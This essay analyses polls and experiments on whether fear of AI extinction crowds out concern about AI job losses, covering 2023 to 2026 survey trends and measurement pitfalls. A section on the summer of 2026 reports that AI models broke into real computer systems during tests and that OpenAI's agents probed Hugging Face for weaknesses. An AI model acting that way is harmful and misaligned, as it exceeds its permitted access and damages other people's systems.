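Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing, including job losses. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) still argues that such talk distracts the public and regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power.

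An experiment can raise people's fear of extinction from AI and measure whether their concern about its present harms changes. The result would help show whether the two fears are separate. If they compete for attention, concern about present harms should fall. If they are independent, it should stay the same, and if both come from a general alarm about AI, it should rise.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice. Participants read headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw no headlines.

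In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. The researchers realised that this might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they instead asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three measures in the third experiment.

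The headlines about existential risks raised ratings of those risks by 0.25 to 0.28 points on the five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of immediate risks were less consistent.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Effect of existential headlines | p, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
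| Capability, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

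Only one of the seven results suggests that existential risks distract people from immediate harms. In May, people who had read about existential risks thought immediate harms would have a smaller impact, though the result narrowly missed significance after correction. The larger June experiment found a slight rise. Averaging the two gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2, so the headlines may have made immediate harms seem very slightly less serious by comparison, but they didn't make them seem less likely.

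On the five-point scale, ratings of immediate risks rose about half to two thirds as much as ratings of existential risks. That fits a mixture of general alarm about AI and a specific worry about extinction. However, only the February rise in ratings of immediate risks remained statistically significant after the correction.

These results count strongly against a large distraction effect, but they are weaker evidence about job losses in particular, because the published effects are for immediate risks as a group. If worry about job losses had fallen while worry about bias rose, the average could have stayed the same. The data are public, so a researcher could rerun the analysis on job losses alone. A researcher could also test whether headlines about present harms reduce fear of extinction, which the article doesn't examine.

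The three ratings also didn't measure how worried people were. A caption in the University of Zurich's press release on the experiments, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reads "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". But participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones and about equal in impact. That is a sensible view of a future catastrophe, and a person who holds it may fear either kind of risk more.

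Ratings are also a weak test of a claim about limited attention, because people can raise one rating without lowering another. The message test by Trippenbach and colleagues had the opposite problem, because the extinction message could gain only if another message lost. A better experiment would have people read the headlines and then divide a real $10 donation between a charity that retrains workers and one that works on keeping AI under human control. Participants could also keep some of the money, so that giving more to one charity wouldn't have to mean giving less to the other.

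Fear of AI catastrophe could distract institutions from job losses even if it doesn't distract individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings, so one on rogue AI may replace one on redundancies even if every member cares about both. Testing this would require records of hearings, grants and staff rather than surveys of the public.

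### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up interviews, so their experiments show only that the effects last for the minutes between reading the headlines and answering the questions. The effects may last longer, but the 0.28-point figure is not evidence of what a month of alarming news would do.

The same limit applies to the finding that readers were not distracted. Reading five headlines takes a few minutes and leaves plenty of attention for other things. If talk of extinction does crowd out concern about jobs, it more plausibly does so over months, as people hear about extinction every day and stop hearing about job losses.

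Clearer Thinking's participants spent longer on the subject. A random half read full descriptions of all 16 concerns, and the rest read one-sentence definitions. Those who read the full descriptions ended up 0.14 points more concerned on average, which wasn't a significant difference, and Travis M. concludes that more detail doesn't reliably increase concern. Judging by the spread of scores, though, the margin of error was about 0.18, so the study could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Hoes and Gilardi found. It also described every danger at once, so it couldn't show whether raising one fear changes another.

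To test for lasting effects, a researcher could send three groups of people news every day for a month: headlines about extinction to one group, headlines about job losses to another, and unrelated news to the third. Asking everyone about both fears at the end of the month, and again three months later, would show whether either fear had grown, whether the other had changed with it, and how quickly any difference between the groups faded.

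## Measuring how both fears change

To find out whether a fear is growing, a pollster has to ask the same kind of sample the same question again and record the dates of each round of interviews. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) is a good model. The center asked a probability panel the same core questions about AI in both of its 2026 surveys. The topline shows both sets of results under each repeated question and lists questions asked only in the spring in a separate section, so that readers don't mistake a new question for a change of opinion.

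Poll dates are easy to get wrong. Rethink Priorities (2023) dates its poll on AI risk to 14 April in its summary but to 21 April in its account of the method. That gap would matter to someone studying the effect of that month's news, but not to someone comparing 2023 with 2026. The trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) use publication dates, so the column for 30 March contains answers from 19 to 23 March.

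Interviewing the same people twice makes a change easier to detect. If each round has a margin of error *m*, and the correlation between people's first and second answers is *r*, the margin for the change is *m* × √(2(1 − *r*)). When *m* is 3.8 points, a change has to exceed 5.4 points to be detected with two separate samples (*r* = 0), but only 3.4 points with the same people and a correlation of 0.6. However, some people drop out, and those who stay may start noticing news about AI because a pollster asked them about it.

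### Joining different pollsters' figures

A journalist who graphed Americans' fear of extinction from AI using whatever polls she could find might plot 46% for April 2023, 16% for August 2025, 27% for June 2026 and 73% for September 2026. Her graph would show the fear falling sharply and then more than quadrupling in 13 months.

Each point on that line measures something different. The 46% is the share of people concerned about AI ending the human race. The 16% comes from a YouGov question that let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and the 27% comes from The Argument asking registered voters whether extinction was likely. The 73% is the share concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". On a question that YouGov repeated, the share concerned about extinction was 46% in April 2023 and 45% in spring 2026.

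Sticking to one polling company doesn't solve the problem. In late June 2025, 35% of American workers told YouGov (2025) that they were concerned about AI costing them their job or some of their hours. Seven weeks later, only 22% said they were very or fairly worried about AI's impact on their current job. It is implausible that more than a third of worried workers stopped worrying in that time. "Impact" ought to cover more than losing a job, so the second figure should, if anything, have been higher. The gap may arise because "fairly worried" is a stronger answer than "somewhat concerned".

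Joining results from different polls into one trend can even show a change in the wrong direction. In April 2023, about six in ten Americans supported a pause in AI development in YouGov's polls, and 51% did in Rethink Priorities' poll. In September 2026, The Express Tribune reports, 48% told Politico's pollsters that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause. The earlier polls asked people to support or oppose a pause, while Politico's asked them to choose between a pause and the benefits of continuing, which 31% preferred. The lower figure therefore may not mean that support fell, and a fall would be strange after three years of increasingly loud warnings.

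### Expectations of fewer jobs

More Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and two pollsters have shown it by repeating a question.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer US jobs over 20 years (McClain and Park) | – | 64% | – | 71% (June) |
| Fewer job opportunities (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | 56% (April) | 70% (March) |
| Workers: own job may become obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 24% (May) | – | 21% (April) | 30% (March) |
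| Workers: losing own job, hours or pay (YouGov) | 35% (July) | 35% (March), 34% (August) | 35% (June) | 36% (March–April) |

The seven-point rise that McClain and Park found at Pew Research Center is too large to be chance. The share expecting fewer jobs also rose among those who gave a definite answer, from 77% to 83%, so the rise isn't a result of fewer people being unsure.

Growing concern about AI in general doesn't explain the rise in the share of people expecting fewer jobs either. Pew also asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 51% were in 2024 and 52% in 2026. The big increase came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. Among people aged 50 to 64, general concern fell by nine points between 2024 and 2026, while the share expecting fewer jobs rose by three. Among under-30s, general concern rose by 16 points and the share expecting fewer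 jobs rose by 12, so the two may be connected for that group.

Quinnipiac found a rise in the share expecting fewer job opportunities that was twice as large as Pew's in half the time. The share expecting more opportunities fell from 13% to 7%, and the share expecting little difference fell from 24% to 18%. The rise may have been faster because Quinnipiac first polled when worry about AI was at a low point. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The share of workers expecting AI to reduce jobs in their own industry also dipped in YouGov's polls, from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, before rising to 41% in spring 2026. If expectations about jobs nationally dipped in the same way, Pew missed the dip because its two surveys fell on either side of it.

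Broader pessimism about AI didn't dip, though. In the June 2025 poll in which only 31% of workers expected fewer jobs in their industry, 47% of Americans thought AI's effects on society would be negative, up from 34% in December 2024. Two readings aren't enough to tell a steady rise from a recovery. Someone comparing the industry figures for 2024 and 2025 would have concluded that fear for jobs was fading, and then a year later that it was surging.

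### Workers' fear for their own jobs

It is less clear whether more workers fear for their own jobs. In Quinnipiac University's polls, concern about becoming obsolete rose nine points in the year to March 2026, but YouGov's figure stayed between 34% and 36% in five polls over nearly three years.

Quinnipiac's nine-point rise and YouGov's one-point rise may be consistent, because sampling error could explain the difference. YouGov's spring 2026 poll included about 500 workers, which gives a margin of error of about 5.4 points for them and 7.6 points for a change between two polls of that size. Quinnipiac's margin for a change is about 6 points if its 2025 sample was similar in size to its 2026 one. The eight-point difference between the two rises therefore has a margin of nearly ten points. A real increase of about five points in fear for one's own job could have produced both results.

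The size of the rise depends on the starting date here too. Quinnipiac University announced its April 2025 results under a headline that workers didn't think their own jobs would disappear. The rise is six points if measured from May 2023 instead, about equal to the margin of error.

Our World in Data charts a longer series from YouGov, which asked twice a year from January 2021 to January 2026 how worried working adults are that their work could be automated within their lifetime. The fixed schedule is valuable because nobody chose the dates in response to the news. However, "within their lifetime" is a loose time limit. A 60-year-old could expect a machine to do her work in 2045 and not mind, because she will have retired.

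### Fear of extinction since 2023

Monmouth University's measure of fear of AI catastrophe is the oldest that has been repeated. The share of people worried rose from 44% in April 2015 to 55% in January 2023. Later polls have to be compared with two baselines that give very different impressions of how common the fear was. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race and 44% thought it at least somewhat likely. Later that month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50.

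Most of the difference between 44% and 22% probably comes from the time limit, since YouGov's question had none. Rethink Priorities also asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, and 72% worried a little or not at all. When choosing the most likely cause of human extinction from a short list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. These results would make excellent baselines, but the September 2026 polls used different questions, so nobody can say whether the 9% or the 72% has changed.

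YouGov has kept asking how concerned people are about extinction.

| Fieldwork | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 19% | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 18% | 46% |
| November 2023 | 18% | 43% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 16% | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 18% | 45% |
| September 2026 | – | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Nationally, concern was about as common in spring 2026 as in April 2023, with a dip in between. It rose from 37% to 43% within three months of 2025, which is just outside the margin of error. Over the same period, the shares who were *very* concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face meetings each rose by five points. A sample that happened to include more worried people could explain these increases, but all four shares were within a point of their new levels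 in YouGov's spring 2026 survey, so opinion probably did change.

The question has changed slightly over the years. In the second April 2023 poll, people could answer that extinction by AI was impossible, an option the 2026 poll didn't offer. The 2026 question also came at the end of a long series of questions, after people had rated ten possible harms from AI, which may have made some of them more worried.

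How "not sure" answers are treated matters more. Their share rose from 11% in November 2023 to 18% in spring 2026. Between those polls, concern rose from 48% to 55% among people who gave an opinion. The published figures show a rise of only two points, which is also correct, because they describe the whole public, including people who were not sure.

### Liberals and conservatives

YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's headline result is for these two groups, so the national figure has to be estimated. If liberals are about 30% of adults, the 19-point rise among them adds nearly six points to the national figure, which was 43 to 46% in 2023. That brings it to roughly half of all adults if concern didn't change among moderates and people with no stated ideology. If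 moderates also became more worried, the figure was a few points higher.

The comparison doesn't show when liberals became more worried, but some of the increase probably happened before the summer of 2026. According to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, Democrats were already nine points more concerned than Republicans the previous winter about a technology ending the human race, though that question wasn't specific to AI. YouGov's published tables for spring 2026 break answers down by party and past vote but not by ideology. A breakdown by ideology would show how much of the 19 points came before April.

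Politics is a plausible cause. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction, as The Express Tribune notes, and conservatives may follow him while liberals react against him. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. The divide was wider in YouGov's poll of 18 to 21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. Respondents could have counted job losses among those risks, so the question doesn't measure fear of catastrophe alone.

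The type of question can reverse which party appears more worried about AI. When YouGov asked for up to three likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats picked AI. This doesn't necessarily mean Democrats found AI less frightening, because 56% of them used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The share picking AI on a question like this could fall over time because people had become more afraid of something else.

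Polls that survey different people each time also can't show whether a group's members have changed their views or the group has gained and lost members. If people who fear AI have started to call themselves liberal, concern among liberals would rise even if nobody had become more afraid.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. One case was the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four others between 30 July and 9 September and analysed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk then issued public warnings in September, and the polls with the highest figures for fear of catastrophe came within weeks.

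The timing suggests that the summer's events increased worry, but few pollsters asked the same question before and after them. Quinnipiac and Politico gave no earlier results for their questions on human survival, so the 73% and 63% figures don't show whether fear rose. Polls by CBS News and AP-NORC in the same month show that worry was widespread, but not that the summer's events caused it. Annenberg's two rounds of interviews were both too early to show the effect, since the second ended in July. In Britain, YouGov described the public as increasingly worried after a week of warnings about AI. This is better evidence of timing, but it concerns AI's impact in general.

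Quinnipiac University did repeat a question about whether AI would do more good or harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share of Americans expecting more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, then was 53% in September. The share expecting more good was 34% in both March and September. The summer's events don't seem to have made people gloomier about AI in their own lives. They may still have raised fear of catastrophe, since a person can find a chatbot useful at work and be horrified that a similar model broke into a company.

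YouGov's extinction question is the only measure of fear of AI catastrophe here that was taken both before and after the summer. If the national figure was about 50% in September, it had risen about five points since spring, which is within the margin of error for two polls of that size. It also rose six points between March and June 2025, without anything like the events of 2026. An increase of this size therefore doesn't need a dramatic explanation.

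### What would link a rise to the incidents

Interviews in April and September are too far in time from the incidents to show whether the incidents frightened people. A pollster could instead use a survey that was already under way when the news broke, and compare people interviewed on the two days before with people interviewed on the two days after. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the news is the most likely reason for any difference in their answers. The pollster has to check that they are alike, because people who answer on the first day tend to differ from those who need several reminders.

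Exact dates matter when measuring how these fears change. Politico's pollsters interviewed people from 13 to 15 September. On 16 September, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the major hack. That story came too late to influence Politico's respondents, but it could have influenced people in YouGov's poll a few days later.

It also helps to ask about a danger that the incidents shouldn't affect. In an invented example, concern about extinction from AI rises from 45% to 53%, while concern about extinction from nuclear war rises from 60% to 63%. Three of the eight points may then reflect a more anxious public, and the other five may reflect news about AI. The method would fail if a war scare happened in the same weeks.

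Pollsters should also ask whether people have heard of the incidents. Most participants in Engagious' August focus groups hadn't heard of the Hugging Face incident. If 30% of the public had heard of the incidents and only they reacted, concern among them would have to rise by about 17 points to raise the national figure by five. If concern rose as much among people who hadn't heard of the incidents, the rise would probably have another cause.

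Even with a well-timed survey, it would be hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings, because the warnings followed so closely and referred to the same dangers. The warnings could have had their own effect. About half of Americans in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed it, while 26% saw the warnings as marketing. Only an experiment that randomly gave people an account of the incidents, the executives' warnings, both or neither could show which mattered more.

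### Whether catastrophic dread is catching up

Quinnipiac found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities and 73% were concerned about human survival, but comparing an expectation with a concern can't show whether one fear is overtaking the other. YouGov's surveys allow a fairer comparison. In spring 2026, YouGov asked the same sample about both fears with the same answer scale, and 76% were concerned about "the replacement of human jobs", compared with 45% about the end of the human race. The gap was almost as wide for those who were very concerned (45% against 18%). Each person rated a random ten of the 15 harms, so about 730 people answered the question on jobs, which is more than enough to detect a gap of 31 points.

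Fear of extinction from AI was more common than workers' fear for their own jobs from 2023 to spring 2026, and the gap barely changed. In 2023, 43% of adults feared extinction (November) and 35% of workers feared for their own jobs, hours or pay (July). The figures were 43% and 35% in June 2025, and 45% and 36% in spring 2026. One figure covers all adults and the other only workers, but that was true each time, so it doesn't affect the trend.

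Until spring 2026, fear of AI catastrophe wasn't getting closer to the higher level of worry about jobs in general, or rising further above workers' fear for their own jobs. The March 2025 reading, when 37% were concerned about extinction, was the lowest in the series, so a comparison that starts there makes the fear seem to be rising fast.

The gap may have narrowed since. If about half of adults were concerned about extinction in September and worry about AI replacing jobs stayed at 76%, the difference shrank from 31 points to about 26. But worry about jobs may well have risen too, and YouGov would have to repeat both questions in one survey to show whether the gap narrowed. No pollster appears to have repeated the September extinction questions and published the results by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether that concern outlasted the news coverage.
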